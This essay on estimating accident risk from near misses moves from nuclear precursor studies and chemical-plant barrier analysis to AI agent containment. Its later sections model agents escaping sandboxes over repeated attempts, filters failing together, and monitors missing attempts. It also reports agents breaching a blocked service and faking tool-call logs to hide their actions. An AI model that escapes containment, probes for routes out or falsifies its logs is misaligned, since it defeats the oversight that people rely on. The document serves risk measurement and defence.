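The Browns Ferry fire started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. It disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. At Rancho Seco, a failed power supply made instruments falsely show that a steam generator had enough water. Without these two events and Three Mile Island, the estimate falls to 0.7 per 1,000 reactor-years.

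The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) summarises its reasons. INPO thought that the study's event trees left out equipment the plants had, gave operators too little credit for improvising, and included some failures that did not matter. INPO also allowed for safety improvements made since the events.

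INPO was right that improvements made the estimate a poor forecast, but Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the rate for 1969 to 1979. INPO also extended the operating period into 1982 without adding precursors from the later years, which would lower the rate even if reactors had not become safer.

Much of the remaining dispute was about judgement. The study assumed a 10% chance that operators would fail to fix a fault they could easily correct from the control room, 50% if they had to go to the equipment, and 100% if no quick repair was possible. INPO often chose much lower figures. For the Browns Ferry fire, the study treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while INPO put it at 5%. Their estimates also differed by a factor of four on whether operators could lower the reactor's pressure and by a factor of ten on whether low-pressure cooling would fail. Together, INPO's figures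 reduced the score from 0.39 to less than 0.004.

The NRC's research office accepted some of the criticism. Its director, Minogue, reported a revised core damage rate of 1.3 to 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. He ranked identifying the most important events as the method's most reliable use and estimating the overall core damage rate as its least reliable, because estimates further along an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation.

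*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), the second study, covered 1980 and 1981 and found an apparent downward trend. Minogue gives a preliminary estimate of about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years for those two years. Most of the drop from the first study's figure came from having no event like Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco, and two years is too short to show that such events had become rarer.

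### How adding scores can count the same risk twice

The summed estimator assumes that each accident begins with exactly one precursor. But one route to an accident can produce several kinds of precursor, and adding all their scores counts that route's risk more than once. The risk analysts Vicki Bier, Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens later examined this bias.

Suppose an accident requires a disturbance, a backup pump that is out of order, and a crew that fails to recover. Disturbances occur once every ten reactor-years, the pump is out of order 1% of the time, and the crew fails 10% of the time. The true accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so 1,000 reactor-years should produce 0.1 accidents on average. An analyst who scored everything would expect this record:

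| What the analyst scores | Expected amount | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances with the pump working | 99 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Disturbances with the pump out of order | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Time with the pump out of order | 10 reactor-years | 0.0099 per year | 0.099 |
| Total | | | 0.298 |

Each row alone gives nearly the right answer, but their sum is three times too high. The first row adds to the sum because the analyst leaves the working pump at its usual failure probability, even though the second row already covers the times when that pump was out of order.

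The NRC's rules reduce this bias. Since 1988 its threshold has excluded routine shutdowns in which all safety equipment worked, which removes most of the first row. When a shutdown and a degraded condition coincide, the programme uses only the higher score. But in this example, the last two rows would still give an estimate about twice the true rate. Using only the second row would remove the bias, but the estimate would depend on about one event.

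The study gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because core damage happened, and INPO objected to adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. NRC staff also argued that this biased the estimate, according to minutes of an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards meeting (ACRS, 1983). The staff preferred to score Three Mile Island like any other precursor, by the probability that its early stages would lead to core damage. A study prompted by an accident will also tend to overstate the long-run rate if it includes that accident.

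A search can also miss precursors. The study's team reread a tenth of the 19,400 reports, found four more precursors, and estimated from this that its original search had found 83% of the total.

### Updating the rate and the conditional probability together

Bayesian methods can treat a near miss as evidence about both how often precursors happen and how often they become accidents. George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh used Bayes' rule to combine expert opinion with operating experience on core melts. Minarick told the advisory committee that the study's calculation was similar to theirs. Stan Kaplan applied Bayesian reasoning to near misses, using the space shuttle as an example.

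A simple version uses a gamma prior for the precursor rate and a beta prior for the conditional probability. If *n* precursors occur in *T* reactor-years and *x* of them become accidents, the posterior mean of the accident rate is

[(a + n) / (b + T)] × [(α + x) / (α + β + n)]

The first bracket is the updated precursor rate, and the second is the updated chance that a precursor becomes an accident. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 100, α = 1 and β = 9. The prior means are then one precursor per 100 reactor-years and a 10% chance that a precursor becomes an accident, which together give one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. If four precursors and no accidents occur over the next 100 reactor-years, the precursor rate rises to one per 40 reactor-years and the chance that a precursor becomes an accident falls to 1 in 14. The accident rate rises to one per 560 reactor-years.

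The four precursors raise the estimate, but by less than they would if the analyst ignored that all four ended safely. An analyst who looked only at accidents would have lowered the estimate after seeing 100 more safe reactor-years. Chemical engineers use a related method to update the failure probability of each barrier.

With very weak priors, the formula becomes (*n/T*) × (*x/n*). The precursor count *n* cancels out, leaving *x/T*, the number of accidents divided by the exposure. Near misses therefore improve an estimate of the accident rate only if the analyst has other evidence about how likely they are to become accidents, such as component tests or a plant model.

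### How the scores compare with what happened

On 24 September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the water supply to a steam generator. A relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. A loss of cooling water and a stuck-open relief valve also led to the damage at Three Mile Island.

The programme did not exist in 1977, so nobody scored the event at the time. Minarick and Kukielka later scored it at about 1 in 800, ranking it 44th of their 52 significant events. It was the only event that INPO scored higher than they did, at up to 1 in 100. NRC staff also thought the study's score was too low. Minarick replied that the plant's report had not adequately described how the flow of emergency cooling water had been cut back.

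Even if Davis-Besse had promptly been scored at 1 in 800, the score would probably not have singled it out as a warning. The model also lacked an important part of the later accident at Three Mile Island. Minogue notes that risk models could predict the equipment failures there but handled operators' harmful actions poorly. An engineer might have learned more from the mechanism described in the 1977 report than from the score.

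The degraded conditions at Davis-Besse in 2002 included cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel's lid. Debris could also have clogged part of the emergency cooling system, and some of its pumps might have failed. The NRC scored the combined risk of core damage at 6 in 1,000. This risk existed before anyone discovered the conditions, but the industry's total did not include it until then.

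The NRC's list includes 16 significant precursors since the start of 1980, with scores that add up to about 0.06. If the scores are right, there was a 94% chance that none of these events would end in core damage, and none did. But this is a weak test of the scores, because there would still have been a 37% chance of the same result if every score had been 16 times too low.

The worldwide record includes more accidents but mixes reactor designs and regulators. By 2011, commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or 1 in 4,800 reactor-years. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately gives five, or 1 in 2,900. The exact 95% interval for three accidents runs from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,650, which includes the American estimate of 1 in 4,000 for 1980 and 1981.

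That agreement does not show that the method would have anticipated Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models only in December 2017, and added high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts judge those risks separately. The summed scores also omit any route to an accident that the analysts have not considered.

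### What the method needs from an industry

The NRC can score precursors because operators must report them, although the requirement has gaps. For example, operators don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several. Voluntary disclosure by AI developers leaves larger gaps. Anthropic did not publish how many misconfigured sandboxes it found or how long each had been misconfigured, and an analyst would need both to score them.

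The method also needs a model of each plant, with failure probabilities for its parts. Reactors keep much the same design for decades, and operators regularly test their pumps, valves and generators, so engineers can estimate those probabilities from experience. An AI developer may change the AI model, the sandbox and the tasks within weeks. An event tree for an agent can still show which steps matter, but there would be less evidence for its branch probabilities.

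The hardest requirement for AI developers to meet is that failures do not adapt. When one generator in a nuclear plant breaks, the second may share its defect, but nothing in the plant searches for a way to disable the second one. The NRC's programme excludes security-related reports, so it has not had to score the actions of an intelligent attacker.

Agents, by contrast, can keep trying. OpenAI's agents got through Artifactory within three weeks of the blocked attempt on 8 May. Suppose an analyst had scored the blocked attempt at 1%, assuming that the barrier stopped 99 attempts in 100. If agents had then made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would have been 63%. It would have been higher if they had learned from each failure or shared what they found.

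## How chemical plants estimate accident rates from near misses

Chemical plants rarely suffer disasters, but they have many smaller mishaps, such as overfilled tanks, leaking valves and alarms that fail to sound. Safety specialists first tried to estimate the accident rate from these by assuming a fixed ratio of mishaps to accidents. Engineers now estimate how often each safety barrier fails, which works better but needs more detailed records.

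### Accident pyramids

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with no injuries. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Such figures can be drawn as a pyramid, and many safety managers have used them to forecast accidents. If a plant had 3,000 near misses a year, a manager would forecast ten major injuries using Heinrich's ratio and five serious ones using Bird's.

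A fixed ratio fails because minor and major accidents often have different causes. Suppose a plant has 600 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and six vapour releases, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The releases are 1% of the near misses but 83% of the risk. If better flooring halved the slips, near misses would fall by about half, but the expected number of fatal accidents would fall by only 8%.

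BP made a similar mistake at its refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that BP had mostly measured and rewarded low injury rates. According to the board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), such rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, because most injuries come from simple accidents such as falls.

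The ratio also depends on how many near misses people report. One risk listed in a refinery business plan from before the explosion was that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". If a new manager had persuaded staff to report twice as many near misses, using a fixed ratio would have doubled the predicted number of disasters, even though the refinery was no more dangerous.

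An online essay, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, applies this reasoning to nuclear war. It cites industrial estimates of 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident and adopts a ratio of 100 to 1. Assuming roughly one near miss a year across nuclear war, epidemics and other global dangers, it concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years. One reader replied with two calculations for nuclear war alone. The first assumed one near miss in each year of a cold war and a ratio of 100 to 1, and gave a risk of 63% per century. (That figure is the expected number of wars, 0.63. The chance of at least one would be 47%.) The second assumed a tenth as many near misses and a ratio of 3,000 to 1, and gave 0.21%. The industrial data can't be used to choose between these estimates, because there is no reason to expect the ratio for factory accidents to hold for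 false missile warnings.

A fixed ratio would be no better for AI agents. They may cheat on tests and attack real companies for different reasons, so multiplying the number of times they cheat by a constant would not give the number of attacks.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis replaces the single ratio with a separate figure for each barrier. The analyst starts with the frequency of an initiating event and multiplies it by each barrier's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the barrier does not work when needed:

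accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

Take an invented tank that receives too much liquid about once a year. A level controller should reduce the flow, but fails one time in ten. An alarm should then prompt an operator to stop the pump, and this also fails one time in ten. Finally, an automatic valve should shut off the supply, and fails one time in a hundred. The tank overflows at a rate of

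1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years

The company compares this with the risk it is willing to accept. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the AI research institute MIRI, puts the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. If every overflow killed one person, this tank would just meet that standard.

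The probabilities of failure on demand come partly from maintenance records. A shut-off valve does nothing on most days, so it can stick without anyone noticing. The same engineer calls this a hidden failure and compares it to a flat spare tyre. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The valve is therefore out of action about 1% of the time.

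Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose maintenance lapses 5% of the time, and during a lapse the controller and the alarm each fail half the time and the valve fails 15% of the time. Over the long run, the controller and the alarm could still each fail on 1 in 10 demands and the valve on 1 in 100, but all three would fail together on about 1 in 530 demands, instead of the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying.

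Something like this happened at Texas City, where a distillation tower overfilled. Typical failure probabilities for its level transmitter, sight glass and backup high-level alarm are 1%, 10% and 15%. If these failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in 6,700 times. On the day of the explosion, none of the tower's level instruments was working properly. Supervisors knew about problems with the transmitter but had signed off on the equipment checks, according to a news release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007).

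### Updating each barrier

Layer of protection analysis usually produces a fixed estimate of the accident rate when engineers design the plant. In 2006 Meel and Seider adapted a nuclear industry method to update such estimates from a chemical plant's own near misses. Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt (2009) extended their work in *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory*. Kalantarnia's master's thesis, *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory* (2009), shows the calculation in detail.

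Each barrier gets a beta prior with parameters α and β, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen α failures in α + β demands. As with nuclear precursors, the analyst adds the new failures and demands to these totals, then divides total failures by total demands.

An event tree shows which barriers each near miss tested. If the alarm stopped an overfill, the controller failed, the alarm worked, and the valve went untested.

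Suppose the priors for the invented tank are Beta(1, 9) for both the controller and the alarm, and Beta(1, 99) for the valve. The prior for the initiating frequency is equivalent to having observed two episodes in two years. Over the next five years, the tank receives too much liquid 12 times. The controller handles eight of these episodes, the alarm three and the valve one, so nothing overflows.

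| | Prior estimate | Five-year record | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much liquid | 1 per year | 12 episodes | 2 per year |
| Controller fails | 10% | 4 of 12 | 5/22, or 23% |
| Alarm fails | 10% | 1 of 4 | 2/14, or 14% |
| Valve fails | 1% | 0 of 1 | 1/101, or 0.99% |
| Tank overflows | 1 in 10,000 years | None | 1 in 1,560 years |

The estimated accident rate is more than six times higher, although no accident has occurred. An analyst who looked only at overflows, with a prior equivalent to one overflow in 10,000 years, would have lowered the estimate to one in 10,005 years.

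Near misses provide more information than the accident record because each one tests every barrier it reaches. The 12 episodes provided 17 barrier results, while the accident record showed only five years without an overflow. The updated estimate still relies heavily on the prior for the valve, because the valve faced only one real demand. But a valve is easy to test, unlike a whole accident. If staff operated it 200 times without a failure, in tests that resembled real emergencies, the estimate would improve to about one overflow in 4,600 years.

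Kalantarnia applies the method to a separator on an offshore platform, a vessel that splits crude oil into gas and liquids. The five-year record contains 280 near misses and no releases. The flow controller had a design failure probability of 2.5%, but it failed in 131 of the 280 cases, which raised the estimate to 21%. The emergency shutdown worked all 43 times it was needed, so its estimated failure probability fell from 20% to 3.8%. The estimated chance that an episode of excess flow would end in a release rose from about 1 in 630 million to 1 in 87,000.

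That increase may be partly due to which episodes were recorded. According to the design figures, the flow controller and its valve should have handled about 268 of the 280 episodes without help, but they handled only 17. Either both were far worse than designed, or most of the episodes in which they worked were not recorded. If about 5,600 routine episodes were missing, adding them would bring both close to their design figures. The data came from safety experts' feedback, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for estimating how dangerous a real separator is.

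The method can also be slow to reflect a change, because it gives old and new data equal weight. In Kalantarnia's gas compressor example, the forecasts for years two to five were 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 abnormal events. The actual numbers were 1, 2, 2 and 1.

### The warnings at Texas City

At Texas City, liquid from the overfilled tower flowed through relief valves into a drum whose stack was open to the air. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid came out of the stack in just under two minutes, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. The same stack had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. It caught fire in two of them. In the other six, it released flammable vapour that could have caused a catastrophe if it had ignited, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

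One of those releases, in February 1994, closely resembled the later disaster. Another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter gave operators a false reading of the liquid level. The refinery investigated only three of the eight incidents, and three of the eight do not appear in any company database.

Kalantarnia used incidents from 1994 onwards to update an event tree of the tower's 17 safeguards and 190 possible outcomes. Over 11 years, the estimated probability of a release during each episode of excess flow into the tower rose about 37-fold, from about 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 104. These probabilities come from dividing Kalantarnia's risk estimates, which are in dollars, by the $10 million value given to a release. *Modelling of BP Texas City refinery accident using dynamic risk assessment approach* (Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt, 2010) concluded from the case that the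 method can predict how likely such events are.

The case is weaker evidence for the method than that conclusion suggests. Kalantarnia built the event tree after the accident, when everyone knew which sequence of failures mattered. The thesis's table of successes and failures for each safeguard contains only zeros, so readers cannot check how the incidents changed the estimates. A manager could also have seen the danger without the 190 outcomes, because the stack had already had a release or a fire about every 16 months.

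A much simpler calculation would have given a strong warning. Six vapour releases in 11 years is 0.55 a year. None of them ignited, so with a Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next one would ignite is 0.5/7, or 7%. Multiplying the two gives about a 1 in 26 chance of an ignited release each year. A uniform prior gives 1 in 15. According to Kalantarnia, plants normally design their safety systems to keep the probability of any release between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The estimate is rough, since six releases are too few to show how often vapour ignites and not every fire would have killed people, but it is hundreds of times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that plants would normally accept for any release.

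The refinery had even more data from the tower's startups. Investigators found too much liquid in the tower in 13 of the 16 startups from 2000 onwards, and at least double the normal pressure in eight, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. If an analyst had started with a Beta(1, 9) prior for the chance that operators would let the liquid level get too high during a startup, these startups would have raised the estimate from 10% to 54%. Kalantarnia's update left out such minor upsets because data were not available for all 11 years.

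BP investigated none of the abnormal startups. It had software meant to alert managers when equipment exceeded its operating limits, but nobody had activated the reporting feature. BP also had not set an upper limit for the liquid level in this tower, so the software would not have flagged a high level even with reporting on.

Even a complete record could have misled an analyst whose prior was too strong. Kalantarnia gives the tower's level transmitter a Beta(11, 1089) prior, equivalent to 11 failures in 1,100 demands. Ten failures in a row would have raised its estimated failure probability only from 1% to 1.9%. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the transmitter was miscalibrated, with settings from a data sheet that had probably not changed since 1975. It showed the liquid below nine feet and falling while the real level rose towards 158 feet. An instrument with a fault like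 that can give a wrong reading every time the tower is too full, so ten failures in a row should prompt an inspection even if the estimated failure probability stays low.

### When a plant records only failures

If a plant records a near miss only when a barrier fails, it loses the number of times the barrier worked. Suppose the operators of the invented tank had recorded only the four episodes that got past the controller. The controller would appear to have failed four times out of four, and its estimated failure probability would be 36% instead of 23%. The effect on the accident rate depends on where the analyst gets the initiating frequency:

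| What the analyst uses | Estimated overflow rate |
|---|---|
| All 12 episodes | 1 in 1,560 years |
| Four recorded episodes, with the true frequency from another source | 1 in 990 years |
| Four recorded episodes, for both the frequency and the barriers | 1 in 2,310 years |
| Overflows only | 1 in 10,005 years |

An incomplete record can therefore make the tank look more or less dangerous than it is. It also makes it unclear which remedy would help, because four episodes that got past the controller could mean that the controller is unreliable, or that it is reliable but something upstream keeps sending too much liquid.

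The public reports of AI containment failures that Bouke audited have the same gap. If a developer reports three successful attempts, its barrier might have failed three times out of three or three times out of 3,000. With a uniform prior, the estimated boundary yield would be 80% in the first case and 0.13% in the second. Readers could tell which case applied if the developer also published the number of blocked attempts.

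## Modelling an escape as a chain of steps

An event tree for an AI agent could begin when the agent gets stuck on its task. The first branch is whether the agent stops and reports the problem, the second is whether it tries something out of scope, and the third is whether a barrier blocks the attempt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists event trees and fault trees among the established methods of risk modelling. But a path through an event tree ends after one pass, whereas a blocked agent can try again. Bouke allows for this with a competing-hazards model, which treats a run as a series of attempts.

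### How risk builds up over repeated attempts

An attempt can be any unit of activity, such as a tool call, as long as the evaluator uses it consistently. Each run has a retry budget of *K* attempts. A hazard is the probability that a run ends in a particular way at a given attempt, if it has lasted that long. The model has four:

- *s*: the agent completes the task as approved
- *g*: the agent stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a person for help
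- *e*: the agent escapes
- *d*: a monitor shuts the run down

Otherwise the run continues, even after a blocked attempt. The hazards compete because whichever ending comes first rules out the others. For example, an agent that completes its task on the third attempt never makes a fourth, on which it might have escaped.

The escape hazard is still the attempt probability times the boundary yield, *e = a × b*, and both can change from one attempt to the next. If *h* is the sum of the four hazards, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

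F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + … , up to the *K*th term

Each term is the chance that the run lasts until a particular attempt and escapes on it. If the hazards stay constant, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Bouke gives two examples with *K* = 10 and no safe stopping or monitor. If the escape and completion hazards are both 1%, *h* is 2% and F(10) is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or 9.1% (the paper prints 9.2%). If both are 10%, F(10) is 44.6%. Escape and completion are equally likely in both examples, but at the lower hazards most runs are still unfinished after ten attempts. The table adds other budgets and a third agent, which usually finishes quickly:

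| Attempts allowed | e = 1%, s = 1% | e = 10%, s = 10% | e = 5%, s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

A test with ten attempts would not distinguish the first agent from the third, although the first is nearly five times as likely to escape when each has 100 attempts. Evaluators therefore cannot apply an escape rate measured at one budget to another unless they also know how quickly runs end. Even then, the hazards may change with the budget, because an agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one with 200.

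Safe stopping matters most when the task is impossible. Then *s* is zero and, with unlimited attempts and no monitor, the probability of escape is *e*/(*e* + *g*). If *e* is 1%, an agent that never stops will eventually escape, but a 4% chance of stopping at each attempt lowers the probability to 20%. A working abort command is therefore a safety control. In Anthropic's January incident, the model repeatedly tried to stop, but the command was broken, so *g* was zero.

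An operator can also rearrange the formula to find the largest budget that keeps the escape probability at or below a tolerance ε:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose the escape hazard is 0.1% per attempt, the completion hazard is 2% per attempt, and the operator will tolerate a 1% overall chance of escape. The operator can then allow at most 11 attempts. If an abort option added an 8% chance of stopping safely at each attempt and changed nothing else, the overall chance of escape would stay below 1% however many attempts the operator allowed.

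These shortcuts assume constant hazards, and results pooled from different tasks are a poor check on that assumption. Suppose the escape hazard at every attempt is 20% for half the tasks and 1% for the other half, and runs end only in escape. Among the runs still going, the average hazard is 10.5% at the first attempt but 3.0% at the eleventh, because most runs on the risky tasks have already ended. Agents would seem to become safer the longer they ran, even though the hazard within each run stayed constant.

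Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result for the hazard of failing a task. A curve of success rates against task length can look the same whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these cases, because the agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ. Runs launched together can also agree because of a shared infrastructure fault, so Zhao compares runs from different batches.

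### Blocked attempts as near-miss data

Each attempt ends in an escape with probability *ab* and in a blocked out-of-scope attempt with probability *a*(1 − *b*). The two add up to *a*. If a log of *n* attempts contains *x* escapes and *y* blocked attempts, the estimates are

a = (x + y) / n and b = x / (x + y)

The first formula works even when *x* is zero, so a record with no failures can still show how often agents try to cross a boundary.

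*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) provides such a record. Coding agents worked on small software projects that contained temptations, such as an access token left in the files or a web address marked "do not use". A filter between the agents and a mock service blocked forbidden requests and logged them. The agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped them every time.

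From the absence of failures alone, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3.3% per step. The blocked attempts also give an attempt probability of 5.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.8% to 12.5%. If the attempt probability stayed the same behind a barrier that let through one attempt in 100, agents would escape about once in 1,800 steps. The five attempts provide little evidence about the filter, since one that let through as many as 45% of attempts would still block five in a row about 5% of the time. However, engineers can test a filter separately, without waiting for an agent to attempt an escape.

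The attempt probability may change without the filter. In a small comparison, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 unfiltered runs (16%). The agents had a different instructions file in those runs, and the difference in rates could also be chance. Bouke cautions that *a* and *b* are not separate properties of the agent and the barrier, because an agent's choices depend on what the environment offers and what has already been blocked.

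All five attempts in Dhuri's filtered steps came from one of the three agents, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Its attempt probability was 17%, while the other two agents made no attempts in a combined 60 steps. The five steps with attempts contained 11 separate requests, so the result depends on whether an analyst counts steps or requests.

An estimate can depend heavily on whether near misses are counted by trial or by blocked action. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under strict security policies and recorded at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials that ran into the network block had an average of 10.5 network denials each, so counting denials as independent near misses would greatly overstate the evidence. The share of trials with a blocked action rose from 14.4% on tasks the policy did not affect to 67.8% on tasks it made impossible. An attempt probability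 estimated from ordinary tasks would therefore be too low for a test suite with many impossible tasks.

Evaluators can miss these events if they score only the final result. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within their permitted scope while looking for a flag, and found 558 runs with violations. An automatic check of the submitted result missed 331 of them. In 285 of those, the agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the flag, because its request was blocked, caused an error or didn't help. To estimate *b*, an analyst would need to separate the blocked requests from those that got through but didn't help.

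Agents can also interfere with the log. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Ozer and colleagues, agents faked their own tool-call records in about 7% of their attempts to conceal their actions. Missing records make the estimated probability of an attempt too low.

### What published evaluations leave out

An analyst estimates the hazard at the fifth attempt by dividing the number of runs that escaped at that attempt by the number still going when it began. This requires a record of every attempt in every run, and of which runs stopped because they reached their budget. Statisticians call runs that reached their budget censored, because nobody observed how they would have ended. An evaluator who records them as failures to escape hides how many could still have escaped.

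Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agents for the information the model needs:

| Information | Evaluations that provide it |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of the above, each as a separate outcome | 20 |
| Blocked attempts distinguished from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Exhausted budgets distinguished from failures, at least in part | 20 |
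| Step-by-step records released, at least in part | 26 |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |

None of the studies provides all the data needed. Only nine release enough to estimate the attempt probability and boundary yield separately, and most of those would need their records relabelled first. The most complete study, which covers 840 runs, recorded attempted and successful violations and separated exhausted budgets from failures, but did not record safe stopping.

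The exact counts are uncertain. When a second reader checked 30 of the evaluations, the two readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts or exhausted budgets, or released its step-by-step records. Bouke also counted silence on the first two questions as a "no", so some evaluators may have made these distinctions without reporting them. But even if every doubtful answer were resolved in the evaluators' favour, no evaluation would meet all the conditions.

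Reports that don't separate attempts from successes can hide large differences between barriers. In one evaluation that recorded both, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or 13% of the runs with an attempt. If the evaluators had published only the three successes, readers might have thought that the agents seldom tried.

### A simulation with assumed inputs

Ozer and colleagues avoid the shortage of data by assuming the probabilities. Their chain has five stages, and each stage's probability depends on inputs between 0 and 1. For containment escape, the formula is

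L = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…

The simulation draws new inputs for each run and makes 100,000 runs under each of four control settings. The table applies the published equations to the average inputs for two of the settings:

| Stage | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a prohibited shortcut | 36% | 36% |
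| It finds a path out of its environment | 53% | 35% |
| The path gives it usable access | 46% | 25% |
| It keeps the access long enough to act | 32% | 21% |
| Nobody detects and stops it in time | 75% | 33% |
| All five, multiplied together | 2.1% | 0.23% |

The full simulation gave 2.498% under weak controls and 0.301% under layered ones. Strong network isolation alone gave 1.868%, and strong monitoring alone gave 1.093%. The simulated rates are higher than the products in the table because the inputs vary from run to run. A very capable agent is more likely to get through each of the first four stages, so an agent that passes one stage is more likely to pass the next.

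The simulation's inputs and coefficients are assumed, so it can rank control settings but does not forecast how often real agents will cause incidents. The 2.498% figure covers only cases in which all five stages occur, so it is not a containment failure rate. At average inputs under weak controls, the probability that the first two stages both occur is 19%.

The ranking held when Ozer and colleagues varied every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction. Layered controls had the lowest rate in all 300 trials and weak controls the highest. This is limited support for the ranking, because a 25% change cannot reverse the sign of a coefficient. Every equation that includes a control assumes that strengthening it reduces risk, so strengthening all of them was almost certain to give the lowest rate.

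The comparison between isolation and monitoring is more informative, but it also follows from the model's structure, in which monitoring affects two of the five stages and isolation affects only one. A developer whose monitor cannot stop an agent in time would have little reason to trust the comparison.

### Agents that search for a way through

An event tree gives each branch a fixed probability. This works for a pump, but Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that it fails for attackers who investigate their options before choosing one. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. In a conventional analysis, the attacker chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and uses A when it won't, the chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%.

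*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* makes a similar criticism of a 2006 US government assessment, concluding that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism. The criticism also applies to agents without hostile intent, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task can also test several routes.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities also assumes that the agent must get through all of them. The calculation is different when any one of several routes is enough to escape. Suppose a sandbox has 20 possible routes out, and each is 99% likely to be sealed. Raftari proposes scoring such a system either by its weakest part, which gives 99%, or by the product of all its parts, which gives 82%. If the routes fail independently and the agent tries all of them, the product is correct, and the agent has an 18% chance of finding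 a way out.

### Barriers that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail at once one time in 10 billion if they were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

Real barriers usually fall between the extremes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), about safety at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, describes how a small shared cause can dominate. Let *c* be the probability that one cause defeats both of two barriers, and let *q₁* and *q₂* be their failure probabilities otherwise:

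probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If *q₁* and *q₂* are each 1% and *c* is 0.1%, both barriers fail about once in 910 times, instead of once in 10,000. Improving either barrier separately would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for 91% of the joint failures.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in filters that check an agent's actions before they take effect. One filter used fixed rules to match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 560 actions that the filters should have blocked:

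| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the two judges' individual miss rates would understate their joint miss rate almost fivefold. Yang calculates an effective number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as about 2.1. The judges' misses overlap partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains.

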